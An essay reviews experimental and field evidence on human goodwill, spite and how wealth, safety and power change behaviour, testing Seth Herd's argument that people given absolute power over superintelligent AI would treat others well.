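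Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested whether people dividing money with a stranger care about what the stranger gets or about what he thinks. Students at Carnegie Mellon University each decided how to divide $10 with a stranger. Before the stranger heard about the game, the experimenters offered each student $9 to leave. The stranger would then get nothing and never learn that there had been money to share. Of the 61 students, 20 took the $9, including 40% of those who had planned to give something.

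Leaving made no sense for a dictator who cared only about how much money each person got. A selfish dictator could have kept all $10, and a kinder one could have kept $9 and given the stranger $1. Dana and colleagues compare the dictators who left to a person who crosses the street to avoid a beggar.

In another version, the stranger would receive any gift as an unexplained addition to his pay for a different task. Only 1 of 24 dictators paid to leave that game, since there was nobody to disappoint, but 13 of the 24 gave something. They gave $1.79 on average, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary game run alongside it, though with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. The giving was not completely secret, because the experimenters knew what each dictator gave.

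People also avoid finding out whether they are hurting anyone. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, let people make a choice without learning how it would affect another person. Many preferred not to know, and they chose the fair option less often.

These experiments make the average gift look much less kind, but they are only weak evidence against a claim that requires so little. If a dictator's *a* is 0.02, he values a dollar for the stranger as much as two cents for himself. Even slight embarrassment will outweigh that, so he can wish the stranger well and still leave with his $9.

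Dana and colleagues note that the ring in Plato's story made the shepherd invisible, and they suspect that a man who was invincible but visible would still feel inhibited. A ruler whom nobody can punish may therefore behave better than the shepherd did, as long as he cannot also control what his subjects know.

### Lost wallets and unexpected money

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reported an experiment on people who, unlike students in a laboratory, did not know they were being studied. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, theatres, post offices, hotels and police stations in 355 cities in 40 countries, saying they had found them in the street. Each wallet was a transparent case holding a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

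The employees who received the wallets wrote to the owner in 40% of cases when the wallet held no money, and in 51% when it did. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets holding $94.15. Employees emailed the owner about 72% of those wallets, compared with 61% of wallets with the smaller sum and 46% of those with no money.

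This result is the opposite of what the simple rule implies. Returning $94 gives the owner $94 and costs the employee the same amount, so more money should mean fewer emails. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 people to guess the American results, and they predicted that the share of employees who emailed would fall from 73% with no money to 55% with the largest sum. The researchers think that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and that keeping a wallet feels more like theft when it holds more cash. People they surveyed agreed that keeping the fuller wallet would feel more like theft.

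Fear of punishment does not seem to explain the result. Security cameras, witnesses and stricter state laws on lost property did not account for the effect of the money. The wallets that the researchers collected still contained more than 98% of the money, so employees were not returning the wallets and keeping the cash.

The key gives the most direct evidence about *a*. It was valuable only to the owner, so it raised *b* without increasing what the employee could gain by keeping the wallet. When the researchers left the key out of some wallets containing $13.45, reporting fell by 9.2 percentage points, so at least some employees must have cared about the owner's loss.

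Those who did not write may have been too indifferent to spend two minutes on an email, but their silence does not suggest that they wished the owner harm. Such indifference was common. Reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, and national income explained little of the difference. Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues (2022) found that the rates also help to predict a country's economic development and the effectiveness of its government, which suggests that they reflect how people there treat one another.

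The employees were at work, however, and someone had just asked them to take care of the wallet. As Scientific American noted, the study does not show what passers-by would do with a wallet found in the street. A receptionist who ignored the request also had to live with doing so, perhaps in front of a colleague, though the presence of witnesses did not change how employees behaved.

Another experiment, reported in *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Ryan Dwyer, William Brady and colleagues, 2023), used much more money. A pair of wealthy donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each, with almost no conditions. On average, the recipients spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited other people, including nearly $1,700 on gifts to charity. The researchers asked half of them to post their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private, and both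 groups were about equally generous.

This supports the goodwill claim, because the sums were large and public praise made little difference. But the recipients had just been lucky, and they reported their own spending to researchers. Much of the money also went to people they knew, which was generous but shows little about how they would treat strangers.

### How concern falls with distance

People tend to be less generous to those they are less close to, which psychologists call social discounting. In the usual task, which Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin introduced in 2006, people imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, where the first might be a wife or best friend and the hundredth someone they barely recognise. They then choose repeatedly between a varying amount of money for themselves and, say, $75 for the person at a particular place on the list. The researcher looks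 for the amount at which they switch from one option to the other.

The results follow a hyperbola. If *V* is the amount the other person would receive and *N* is that person's place on the list, someone will give up *V* / (1 + *kN*), where *k* measures how steeply concern falls. With a *k* of 0.05, a person would give up about $71 so that the first person on the list could have $75. The same person would give up $50 for the tenth and $12.50 for the hundredth. Dividing these amounts by $75 gives the weight *a*, which falls from 0.95 for the first person to 0.17 for the hundredth.

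*Social discounting and anti-/pro-sociality*, a meta-analysis, supports this shape. People gave similar answers whether the money was real or imaginary, which is reassuring because people might overstate their generosity when it costs them nothing. Those whose concern fell more steeply with social distance also behaved less prosocially in other ways, but the correlation was only −0.23. That means differences in social discounting account for about 5% of the differences in the other behaviour, so the task only weakly predicts how any particular person will act.

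An *a* of 0.17 for a near-stranger is far above Herd's threshold, but most of the people affected by a powerful person's decisions are much more socially distant. If the same curve continued, the weight would be about 0.02 for the thousandth person and 0.00002 for the millionth. Nobody has a ranked list of a million people, so these figures only illustrate how quickly concern might shrink.

The curve also approaches zero without crossing it. The standard task can't detect ill will, because it lets people choose how much to give up for someone but doesn't let them pay to make him worse off. A man who hates the hundredth person on his list therefore makes the same choices as one who is indifferent to him.

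### People who pay to destroy a stranger's money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let players in groups of four destroy one another's winnings. Destroying money cost a player between 2% and 25% of the amount destroyed, and he got nothing in return. Under the simple rule, a player would do this at the lowest price only if his *a* was below −0.02. More than 60% of the players destroyed others' money, and about half of all the winnings were destroyed.

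These players had some grounds for resentment, because the experimenters had given certain players an arbitrary advantage. The richer players lost more, and many who destroyed money, especially the disadvantaged, seemed to care whether their target deserved it. Some of what looks like spite was therefore a sense of unfairness. Herd could reasonably object that the experimenters had set the players against one another, which is not his idea of good circumstances.

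In Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh's *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), two players could each destroy some of the other's money but gained nothing by it. In one version, the computer also destroyed money at random, so a victim could not tell whether the other player was to blame. Players in that version destroyed money in almost 40% of their decisions, but players did so much less often when the victim would know who had done it.

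List's criticism of the dictator game applies here in reverse. A player whose only possible action is to destroy money may do it because he is bored or thinks the experimenter wants him to. The stakes were also only a few coins, and someone who would destroy a stranger's small change might be horrified at the idea of burning down the stranger's house.

Even so, the result is some evidence against the goodwill claim, especially because players in this game became nastier once nobody could retaliate. Fear of retaliation had apparently been restraining them, as Hobbes thought it restrained proud men.

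### How many people enjoy cruelty

A person may destroy someone's money out of envy or boredom without enjoying the other's distress. Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus (2013) looked for enjoyment in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*. They asked 71 students to choose between killing live bugs in a modified coffee grinder, helping someone else to kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and putting a hand in painfully cold water. The bugs had names, including Muffin. About 27% chose to kill them, another 27% chose to help, 34% chose the toilets and 13% chose the cold water. (A hidden barrier kept the bugs safe.)

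The students who chose killing had scored higher on a questionnaire about sadism, and the more bugs they thought they had killed, the more they said they enjoyed it. But all four jobs were unpleasant, and someone who dislikes insects might have preferred using the grinder to cleaning a toilet, so the 27% is not an estimate of how many people are sadists.

In a second experiment, students could blast loud noise at an opponent who never did the same to them. Students with any of several callous personality types did so when it was easy, but only those who scored high on sadism would first work through a boring task to earn the chance. These students acted as if their *a* were negative, since they worked to make someone else uncomfortable, whereas the other callous students acted more as if their *a* were close to zero.

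Psychopathy, a pattern of callousness, weak guilt and often recklessness, is rare. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled studies of more than 11,000 adults and estimated that 4.5% of the general population were psychopathic. The estimate depends heavily on the criteria researchers use, and it fell to 1.2% when the team counted only studies that used the standard clinical checklist. Psychopathy is probably more common among people in power.

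In the comments on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, Herd guesses, from his reading about malevolent people, that fewer than 1% of people are plainly sadistic towards most other beings. None of these studies contradicts him, because none measured general sadism in a representative sample. But the money-burning experiments suggest that many more people will do a small harm to a particular person when they think nobody will find out.

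### When helping costs almost nothing

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, his longer post on the subject (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Herd argues that people with absolute power could be generous while giving up very little. His argument therefore doesn't depend on people being generous in ordinary circumstances, where giving requires more sacrifice. He says most people give little to strangers, but very few give exactly nothing.

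Under this rule, whether someone helps depends partly on how much he must give up. Suppose a man's *a* is 0.02 and he can do something worth 10 to a stranger. He values the stranger's gain at 0.02 × 10, or 0.2, so he helps if he must give up 0.1 but refuses if he must give up 1. When he helps, the stranger gains the full 10, even though the man is no kinder than when he refuses.

If the man cared a hundred times less, the stranger's gain would be worth only 0.002 to him. He would refuse in both earlier cases, but he would still help if he lost only 0.001 by it. As long as he has any goodwill, he will help when he loses little enough. When helping takes almost nothing from the helper, whether *a* is above or below zero matters more than how large it is. Herd therefore thinks it is enough for people to care about others' wellbeing "even a tiny bit more than they want them to suffer".

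Herd applies the argument to the Russian nobles who owned serfs in the nineteenth century, though he says he learned about them entirely by asking two AI models. In his account, the nobles could have eased their serfs' lives by lowering the serfs' dues, with little loss of comfort to themselves, but did not because it would have cost them something. He concludes that they gave their serfs' welfare a small but positive weight, and would have been kinder if kindness had required no sacrifice.

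The nobles' behaviour fits that conclusion, but it fits an *a* of zero equally well. Someone who refuses to help at a sacrifice of 1 might help at 0.1 or might never help, and a historian who sees only the refusal cannot tell which. Evidence about the sign of *a* has to come from cases where helping took little sacrifice, such as the key in the wallet.

### Where the argument breaks down

People are more likely to act on bad intentions, as well as good ones, when they have to give up less to do so. If the man's *a* is −0.02, a loss of 10 to the stranger is worth 0.2 to him, so he will not give up 1 to cause it, but he will give up 0.1. In ordinary life, people often don't act on mild ill will because doing so is tiring, expensive or dangerous, but a person with enough power faces none of those obstacles.

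This is a problem even for someone whose goodwill outweighs his ill will overall. A ruler with a hundred subjects might have an *a* of 0.02 towards 99 of them and −0.05 towards the last, who once humiliated him. His weights add up to 1.93, so he is basically good by Herd's definition. But he can treat his subjects differently, helping the 99 and ruining the last one while giving up almost nothing in either case. Herd accepts that people may bear grudges against particular people or groups and expects the average result to be very good anyway, but the hundredth subject could still be ruined.

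Helpers may also still have to give up a lot, since they could have used the same resources for something else. Suppose a rich man wants to flood a valley to make a lake for sailing. The lake is worth 1 to him, and the people in the valley would lose 10. If the weight he gives their losses, *a*, is 0.02, he counts their loss as 0.2 and floods the valley. If he would lose only 0.1 by using an empty valley nearby, he puts the lake there instead.

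Abundance can keep people from competing for the same valley by providing a second one. This works reliably for people whose wants are limited, and Herd asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone. But some people want as much as possible of something, or want one particular place, and other people may always be in their way.

Competition can also leave people with little to spare for strangers. Herd's opponent in the debate, who writes as cousin_it, argues that competition can use up any amount of resources, because whoever stops spending on it loses to those who continue. Herd replies that people cannot keep building weapons forever without using them, so the situation should eventually stabilize, and that even 1% of a fast-growing economy would make everyone richer than ever. Neither shows how long the competition would last, and Herd's reply assumes that the winners would leave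 that 1% for everyone else.

The wish for rank causes a different difficulty, because it can turn a positive *a* negative. A man might give his neighbour's comfort a weight of 0.02 and his own lead over the neighbour a weight of 0.03. His net weight on the neighbour's comfort is then −0.01, so he would rather the neighbour stayed poor, even if making him rich cost nothing. He doesn't hate the neighbour, and might be the first to help if the neighbour's house burned down.

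A man so far ahead that nobody could catch up might stop minding when others gain. If he wants to own the largest house, he can give everyone else a good one and still have the largest. But his lead does not help if he wants other people to obey or admire him, because their independence takes away what he enjoys. There is also no amount of wealth that can give everyone a high rank.

A commenter on the debate similarly argued that many people are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. Herd agreed that competition for social standing could remain. But he thinks it is much less stressful than the prospect of torture after a coup, and that a ruler can most easily earn people's good opinion by giving them what they want. He also admitted that being horrible earns status with some crowds.

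### Whether harm for a small gain is ordinary evil

Another commenter criticized how Herd's longer post used the historical examples. Herd had argued that people such as the Russian nobles mostly caused suffering for practical reasons and seldom for its own sake. The commenter replied that evil is ordinarily like this. Nearly everyone has sexual desires and chances to snatch a weaker person's purse, the commenter argued, and a good person does not hurt others even when tempted. On this view, a man who would do great harm for a little pleasure or profit is already evil, even if he would never pay to do harm for its own sake.

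Under the simple rule, Herd and the commenter seem to be describing the same man. Someone whose *a* is 0.02 will hurt another person whenever his own gain is more than a fiftieth of the other's loss. He will take $10 from a widow even when losing it harms her forty times as much as having it helps him. Herd calls him basically good because his *a* is above zero, and the commenter calls him evil because it is so close to zero.

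Herd replied that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism, and that this is enough, on average, for a good future. He was discussing a ruler whose AI could outproduce everyone else, so profit would no longer be a motive. He also thought it childish to suppose that only evil people do bad things. Many people have strong principles, he said, but having weaker ones does not make someone sadistic or amoral. He repeated that he did not consider the arrangement safe.

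This answers the part of the objection about money, since a ruler who can have anything made for him has no reason to rob a widow. It does not answer the part about pleasure, because some pleasures require another person, who may be unwilling. Herd says elsewhere in the debate that a ruler who was not very sadistic would prefer partners who liked and respected him. That is probably true of many rulers, and someone with a small positive *a* would choose a willing partner over an unwilling one if he wanted them equally. But the same small *a* would not stop him if he wanted the unwilling one much more.

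The commenter's idea of goodness also describes the behaviour in the experiments better than Herd's does. The employees who returned $94 and the students who did not take earned money seem to have been following a rule against stealing, rather than weighing a stranger's gain at a few hundredths of their own. That rule protected the stranger much better than a small amount of goodwill would have, which makes ordinary people look better than the goodwill claim requires. But List's students followed the rule far less often when the money was a windfall and the instructions allowed them to take it, and an absolute ruler decides for himself what belongs to whom.

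## What more money and less danger change

To find out whether becoming richer or safer makes people kinder, researchers have to compare people who have more money, or face less danger, with people who are otherwise like them.

Suppose two women care equally little about strangers, but one has $200 to last until payday and the other has $200,000 in the bank. The richer woman will more readily give a beggar $20 because she will not miss it. In the simple rule, money has lowered *c*, what she gives up by helping, but has not changed *a*, the weight she gives to a stranger's gain. So larger gifts from richer people do not by themselves show that they have more goodwill.

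### Whether richer people behave worse

In the early 2010s, several much-publicised studies suggested that rich people behaved worse than poor people. The best known was *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012). Observers stood at a busy junction in California and rated passing cars from 1 to 5 by make, age and appearance. Drivers of high-status cars were more likely to cut in front of others. At a pedestrian crossing, they were more likely to drive on past someone waiting to cross, although that sample included only 5 cars in the lowest category and 13 in the highest. In the laboratory, people who placed themselves higher on the social ladder were more likely to exaggerate their score in a dice game with a cash prize.

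Only one of the seven studies tested whether high rank causes bad behaviour. Piff and colleagues asked some people to compare themselves with those who had the least money, education and respect, and others to compare themselves with those who had the most. They then offered everyone sweets from a jar supposedly meant for children in a nearby laboratory. People who had compared themselves with those who had the least took 1.17 sweets on average, and the others took 0.60. The exercise made nobody richer or safer, so the result, if sound, is better evidence about the effects of the pride that worried Hobbes than about the effects of having plenty.

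There are reasons to doubt the seven studies on class and unethical behaviour. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) cites a calculation by Gregory Francis. Each study was small enough that it could easily have missed a real effect by chance, so Francis put the probability that all seven would succeed at 2%. He suspected that less successful results had gone unpublished. Two later attempts to replicate the work failed.

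Korndörfer and colleagues used large surveys, mainly from Germany and the United States. People of higher social class were more likely to donate to charity, volunteer and help others in everyday life. They were also more trusting and trustworthy in a money game with a stranger. None of the eight studies found that higher-class people were less prosocial overall.

The surveys also help explain a common belief that the poor give a larger share of their income. In one set of American figures, donors in the lower income groups gave 4.3% of their income, and donors in the highest group gave 2.1%. These figures leave out everyone who gave nothing, and poor households are more likely to give nothing. If 20% of poor households and 70% of rich ones donated, the average across all households, including those that gave nothing, would be 0.86% of income for the poor and 1.47% for the rich.

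Rich people may feel more pressure to exaggerate their generosity in surveys. Surveys also can't show whether someone gives more because they care more about others or because they have more to spare.

### A letter for Joost

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, avoided both problems by putting on the uniform of the Dutch postal company and delivering 360 letters to the wrong houses. Half went to rich households, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and half to poor households, with an average of about €27,000. The envelopes were thin enough for anyone to see a card from a grandfather to his grandson Joost and a gift of €5 or €20. The gift was either a banknote or a bank-transfer card that only Joost could use, so a household had nothing to gain by keeping the card.

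Rich households returned 81% of the letters, compared with 38% for poor households. The gap was large even for the transfer cards, of which rich households returned 86% and poor households 48%. When the envelope held cash, poor households returned only 28%, which suggests that some of them needed the money.

Among poor households, the chance of returning a letter fell by about 8 percentage points with each week after wages and benefits arrived. Rich households showed no such decline. Rich and poor families also differ in education, upbringing and much else, but letters delivered early and late in the month went to similar families. The decline is therefore better evidence than a comparison of rich and poor families that being short of money makes people less helpful, perhaps because people who are working out how to pay for dinner have little attention left for a stranger's post.

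Even just after payday, though, rich households were 31 percentage points more likely than poor ones to return a transfer card. Andreoni and colleagues checked several explanations for the gap and found that most poor tenants they surveyed looked in their mailboxes daily and knew how to return a letter. When they offered households €20 to post an envelope, 60% of the poor ones and 69% of the rich ones did it. Rich households were more willing to forward a stranger's gift than to post an envelope for €20.

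Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop concluded in *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, that the rich and the poor did not differ in how much they cared about others, once they accounted for the pressures of poverty and the lower value of money to the rich. By 2021 they no longer claimed to know what explained the remaining gap, and suggested that education and social standing might contribute.

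*Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour* reports another field experiment, in which researchers left stamped letters around the suburbs of a city and counted how many reached their destination. More letters arrived from suburbs where people had more education and better jobs. The residents' economic resources and the local crime rate made no consistent difference, which is weak evidence against the view that wealth and safety make people kind.

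### How small the link is

The largest summary of this research is *Social class and prosociality* (2025), a meta-analysis in which Junhui Wu and colleagues combined 471 studies of more than 2.3 million people. They found that people of higher class were slightly more prosocial, with a correlation of 0.065, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means that class predicts prosociality perfectly.

A correlation of 0.065, when squared, means that differences in class account for about 0.4% of the differences in prosociality. If both followed bell curves, the higher-class person in a random pair would be the more prosocial one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

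*Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) also reports that the correlation varied, from 0.079 when helping required real time or resources to 0.039 when people only stated their intentions. One would expect this if richer people could afford to help more but did not particularly want to. The correlation was 0.065 when others could see the behaviour and only 0.016 when it was private. *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (Wu, 2025) suggests that people of higher class may care more about how generosity affects their reputation. Few studies compared public and private behaviour, so the contrast is uncertain, but it gives no reason to expect that wealth makes people better in private.

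The link between class and helping also depends on whether the helper meets the person in need. In *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (2026), Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke reanalysed 245 of the studies. When helping cost money and involved no contact, as with a donation to charity, the correlation with class was 0.12. When people dealt with each other directly, it was close to zero. Stark and colleagues think this is because working-class people have less money to help with but feel more obliged to help someone in front of them, since they depend on their neighbours for repairs and child care.

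In a long-running German survey, people of higher class were more likely to say that the course of their lives depended on themselves, and people who said so spent less time caring for others. The effect was tiny and rested on a single question about independence. Still, it runs against the hope that security makes people kinder, since part of being secure is not needing anyone.

### When chance hands out the money

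Lotteries are a better test of causation, because luck decides which players become richer. Geys and Sørensen (2025), in *Transitory Income Windfalls and Charitable Giving*, used official records to follow Norwegian lottery winners from 1993 to 2021. Small wins did not meaningfully change their donations. After wins of more than $10,000, people were more likely to donate for years afterwards, and those who donated gave away a larger share of their annual income.

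This shows that money can lead people to give more, but not that it makes them care more about others. A woman who wins $100,000 and earns the same salary as before can give away more of that salary without caring about others any more than she did. A better measure is what she gives as a share of everything she now has.

Kotsadam and Somville (2024), in *Wealth and charitable giving*, came closer to that measure. They offered winners and losers of a large housing lottery in Ethiopia the chance to give money to charities. Winning made people much wealthier, but winners were no more likely than losers to donate. Winners gave slightly larger amounts, but not a larger share of their wealth. The $10,000 gifts to people in seven countries fit this result. Big Think reported that recipients in poorer countries spent as much of the money on others as recipients in richer ones.

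Donations don't measure whether wealth also stops people from doing harm. Researchers who matched Swedish lottery wins to criminal records found no sign that winners or their children went on to commit fewer crimes. Poor people are convicted of crimes more often than rich people, but most of that gap probably comes from differences other than money.

Regular payments to poor families have had more encouraging results. In 2024, the American nonprofit OpenResearch reported on an experiment that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 spent about $22 a month more on helping others than the comparison group did. That is a small part of the extra money, but they had many needs of their own.

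In Kenya, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues (2019) found that husbands hit their wives less often after a charity gave the household a cash grant, whether it paid the husband or the wife. This fits the idea that some cruelty comes from strain, such as debt. Sexual violence, however, fell only when the wife received the money, apparently because it gave her some power to object.

The best evidence that money changes character comes from a study of children in North Carolina. Equitable Growth's *For kids' future, money does matter* describes how researchers were already following the children when the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino. The tribe began paying each adult member about $4,000 a year from the profits. This raised family incomes, which had averaged about $22,000, by roughly a fifth, and the parents had done nothing to earn the money. Families in the same area who did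 not belong to the tribe received nothing, so the researchers could compare the two groups of children before and after the payments began.

Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?*, found that the payments had large benefits for the children's emotional health, behaviour and personality during adolescence. The children became more conscientious and more agreeable, which includes being considerate and cooperative. Those who started with the most problems improved most.

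The parents' relationships also improved, which Akee and colleagues think may be part of the explanation. Brookings' *Want kids to behave better* adds that parents did not appear to work more or less, and that the payments probably relieved them of uncertainty and stress. The payments were permanent, so they gave families security as well as income.

This is one of the few studies in which security seems to change people's character and not just their behavior in the moment. But the children were still growing up, and much of the benefit may have come from calmer parents. Adults' personalities change more slowly, so someone who becomes secure at fifty may not change as much. The payments also never stopped, so nobody knows whether the children would have stayed considerate if they had.

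### What people do in danger

Sociologists who study disasters have usually found that people behave well in them, which is evidence against the idea that threat makes people selfish. Neighbours dig each other out of collapsed houses and share food, and looting is less common than the public expects.

John Drury and colleagues (2009) collected accounts from survivors of the London bombings of July 2005, in which suicide bombers killed 52 people on underground trains and a bus. Passengers sat in dark, smoky carriages, and many thought they were about to die. Survivors described strangers comforting one another, sharing water and tying up wounds much more often than they described anyone pushing past. Many said they had felt united with the other passengers. People who had behaved badly would have been less keen to give accounts, but they would have found it hard to stop others from mentioning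 what they did.

Shipwrecks are less comforting, because a place in a lifeboat for one passenger may mean death for another. On the *Titanic*, which took more than two and a half hours to sink, women and children were much more likely to survive than men. Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson (2012) examined 18 shipwrecks over three centuries and found the *Titanic* unusual. Women generally survived less often than men, and crew members more often than passengers. The *Titanic*'s captain had ordered that women and children go first, and his officers enforced the order, some with guns.

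Danger therefore affects people in different ways. A passenger who shares her water in a tunnel loses little, and she and the injured man beside her both want to get out, whereas a man who gives up his seat in a lifeboat loses his life. Herd's account of bad behaviour depends on rivalry, so the lifeboat is closer to what he means by bad circumstances than the tunnel is.

In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), Michal Bauer, Christopher Blattman and colleagues reviewed studies of people exposed to war in Sierra Leone, Uganda, Burundi and other countries. People who had suffered more violence tended to become more cooperative afterwards. They joined more community groups and were often more generous in experimental games, in some cases many years after the fighting ended. In several of these wars, the violence was haphazard enough that the victims probably did not differ much from their neighbours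 beforehand.

This counts against the simple story that threat makes people worse and safety makes them better. On average, the victims cooperated more than neighbours who had been through less. Someone defending Herd could point out that the researchers met most of the victims in peacetime, once they were safe, but by then their neighbours were equally safe.

Much of the extra kindness went to members of the victims' own group. Bauer and colleagues found less evidence about how victims treated outsiders, but threat can turn people against those they associate with an enemy, and someone who helps a neighbour after an attack might still abuse an outsider. The FBI recorded 28 hate crimes against Muslims in the United States in 2000 and 481 in 2001, the year of the September 11 attacks.

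If threat raises *a* for people on one's own side and lowers it for people on the other, safety would do the reverse, and the total Herd uses to judge a person could rise or fall. A minority that a frightened ruler regards as disloyal could benefit greatly if he became safe. His own supporters might find that he cared less about them once he no longer needed them.

### Harsh countries and happy ones

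Living for decades among corruption and violence may affect people differently from a single bad day or even a war. Ingo Zettler and colleagues (2025) studied this using the "dark factor", a measure of what callous, manipulative and spiteful personalities have in common. People with high scores pursue their own advantage while ignoring, accepting or even enjoying the harm they do to others, and hold beliefs that justify it. Nearly 1.8 million people in 183 countries filled in an online questionnaire.

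Scores tended to be higher in countries that had more corruption, inequality, poverty and violence about twenty years earlier. Zettler and colleagues found a similar pattern among American states. They think people in such places learn that others will exploit them and that it is foolish not to do the same.

Because the study measured conditions first, the people who answered the questionnaire are less likely to have created them. But selfish people may still have caused the corruption earlier, since countries that were corrupt twenty years ago were often corrupt fifty years ago too. People who look for a personality test on the internet may also differ from others in their country, and the size of that difference may vary between countries such as Denmark and Nigeria. The study supports the idea that harsh conditions produce harsh characters, but it cannot show how much harsh people would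 soften if conditions improved.

Shawn Rhoads and colleagues (2021) compared 152 countries on seven kinds of altruism, including helping strangers, volunteering and donating blood, bone marrow or a kidney. These were generally more common in countries where people were more satisfied with their lives.

Well-being may lead people to help, but helping also makes people happier, and a country full of helpful people is a pleasant place to live. Some of these acts also depend on institutions. A generous woman in a poor country cannot give a kidney to a stranger if no nearby hospital can transplant it.

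### Feeling safe for a few minutes

Psychologists have tried to make people feel safe in the laboratory, which could help show whether feeling safe causes people to treat others better. Most of these experiments draw on attachment theory, according to which people who can count on someone to comfort them have more attention to spare for others' troubles. Mario Mikulincer and colleagues (2005) had students watch a woman perform a series of increasingly unpleasant tasks, one of which involved a tarantula. The woman, an actor, eventually seemed too distressed to go on. Some students had just seen the name of a person who made them feel secure, in some cases too briefly to notice it. These students felt more compassion and were more willing to take her place.

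If a name on a screen could do this, years of real security might do much more. Omri Gillath and colleagues (2022) combined more than a hundred experiments of this type in a meta-analysis and found a moderate effect on average. But the outcomes included mood and many other things besides kindness. Psychologists call such subtle reminders priming, and they have become wary of it because several famous priming effects disappeared when other laboratories repeated the experiments with more people. Even if this effect is real, it concerns the comfort of being loved. A tyrant in an impregnable palace can be safe from attack without feeling loved, and Xenophon's Hiero complained that he could not tell whether anyone loved him.

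Outside the laboratory, people with more support from others do report behaving better. Wang, Ran and colleagues (2024), in *The association between social support and prosocial behavior*, pooled 92 studies of more than 74,000 people and found a correlation of 0.41, about six times the correlation with social class. (Elsewhere in the paper they give the overall figure as about 0.32, which would still be much larger.)

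Most of the difference between 0.41 and 0.065 may have little to do with kindness. The studies relied heavily on questionnaires, and children who like to think well of their lives will report both that their friends help them and that they help their friends. Helpful children also attract more support. Of the 418 results, 408 came from studies that measured everything at the same time, so they cannot show whether the support or the helpfulness came first. The average participant was 15, and nearly all the results came from East Asia and other Eastern cultures.

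Good circumstances might make people more prosocial simply by putting them in a good mood, as the dimes in the telephone booths supposedly did. *The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025) is a meta-analysis of experiments on moods that had nothing to do with the person in need, undertaken because the effects in the literature were inconsistent. A good mood would also be weak support for the claim that secure power makes people better, because people get used to good fortune, and a ruler's good mood would not last through decades in power.

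### Relief from hardship and wealth beyond need

In these studies, behavior improved most clearly when people got more of something they had been short of. Poor Dutch families returned more letters just after they were paid, Kenyan husbands hit their wives less, and the casino money helped the worst-off children most. When people were already comfortable, or received far more money than they immediately needed, they mostly just gave larger gifts, which could be explained without any increase in goodwill.

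The difference makes sense because debt and hunger take up people's attention and shorten their tempers. Enough money removes these problems, but someone who can already pay all their bills doesn't get that benefit from another million.

In a dictator game, people with at least €1 million in the bank gave more to poor strangers than players in any earlier study had given. They were also more generous when the stranger had no power than when he could punish a low offer. This is a good sign for Herd, although the sums were small relative to the millionaires' wealth.

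Billionaires could give away far more than they do without noticing. *Forbes* grades the 400 richest Americans by the share of their fortunes they have given to charity, not counting money still in their own foundations. In its recent lists, most of those it graded had given away less than 5%. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that campaigns against inequality, reviewed the results of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth in their lifetimes or wills. It found that of the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had more than doubled after inflation. Only one living couple had fulfilled the pledge.

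If comfort is all billionaires want from their money, these figures are hard to reconcile with even modest goodwill. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who has twice as much. On that assumption, a dollar is worth a million times more to a family with $10,000 than to a man with $10 billion. If he weighs the family's welfare at a thousandth of his own, he should keep giving to such families until a dollar is worth only a thousand times more to them than to him. By then he would have given away 99.9% of his fortune and have $10 million left. A man who stops after giving away 5% is acting as if his *a* were about one millionth.

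Few billionaires can care that little. Some intend to leave their money to charity when they die, and others doubt that charities would use it well. Many hold most of their wealth as shares in a company they control, and selling the shares would mean giving up that control. Some enjoy being richer than other people. Herd could add that most billionaires still have competitors, so their circumstances are not good in his full sense.

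But the wish for control and rank seems to keep a great deal of money from people who need it, even when the owner could give it away without losing any comfort. Someone who is already rich when he comes to power has probably already had most of whatever moral improvement money can bring. Security could still free him from the fear of his rivals, which wealth has never done completely.

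## What holding power does to a person

Money makes people less dependent on others, but it doesn't give them control over anyone. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on the effects of having such control. In a typical experiment, students write about a time when they had power, or act as a manager for half an hour, and then divide some money or respond to someone who needs help. Since 2003, much of this work has tested or challenged one theory.

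### From rewards to action

In *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) started from the observation that people with power live in different surroundings from people without it. Psychologists distinguish an approach system, which drives people towards things they want, from an inhibition system, which makes them stop and look for danger. The theory is that power activates the approach system and powerlessness activates the inhibition system.

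Suppose a woman becomes head of a hospital ward. People laugh at her jokes and give her the better office, and few of them can punish her. As a result, she notices opportunities more than dangers, feels cheerful, and makes quick judgments. She then does what she wants with less hesitation, which psychologists call disinhibited behaviour. The opposite happens to a new nurse on her ward, who is watchful and uneasy, thinks before he speaks, and often says nothing.

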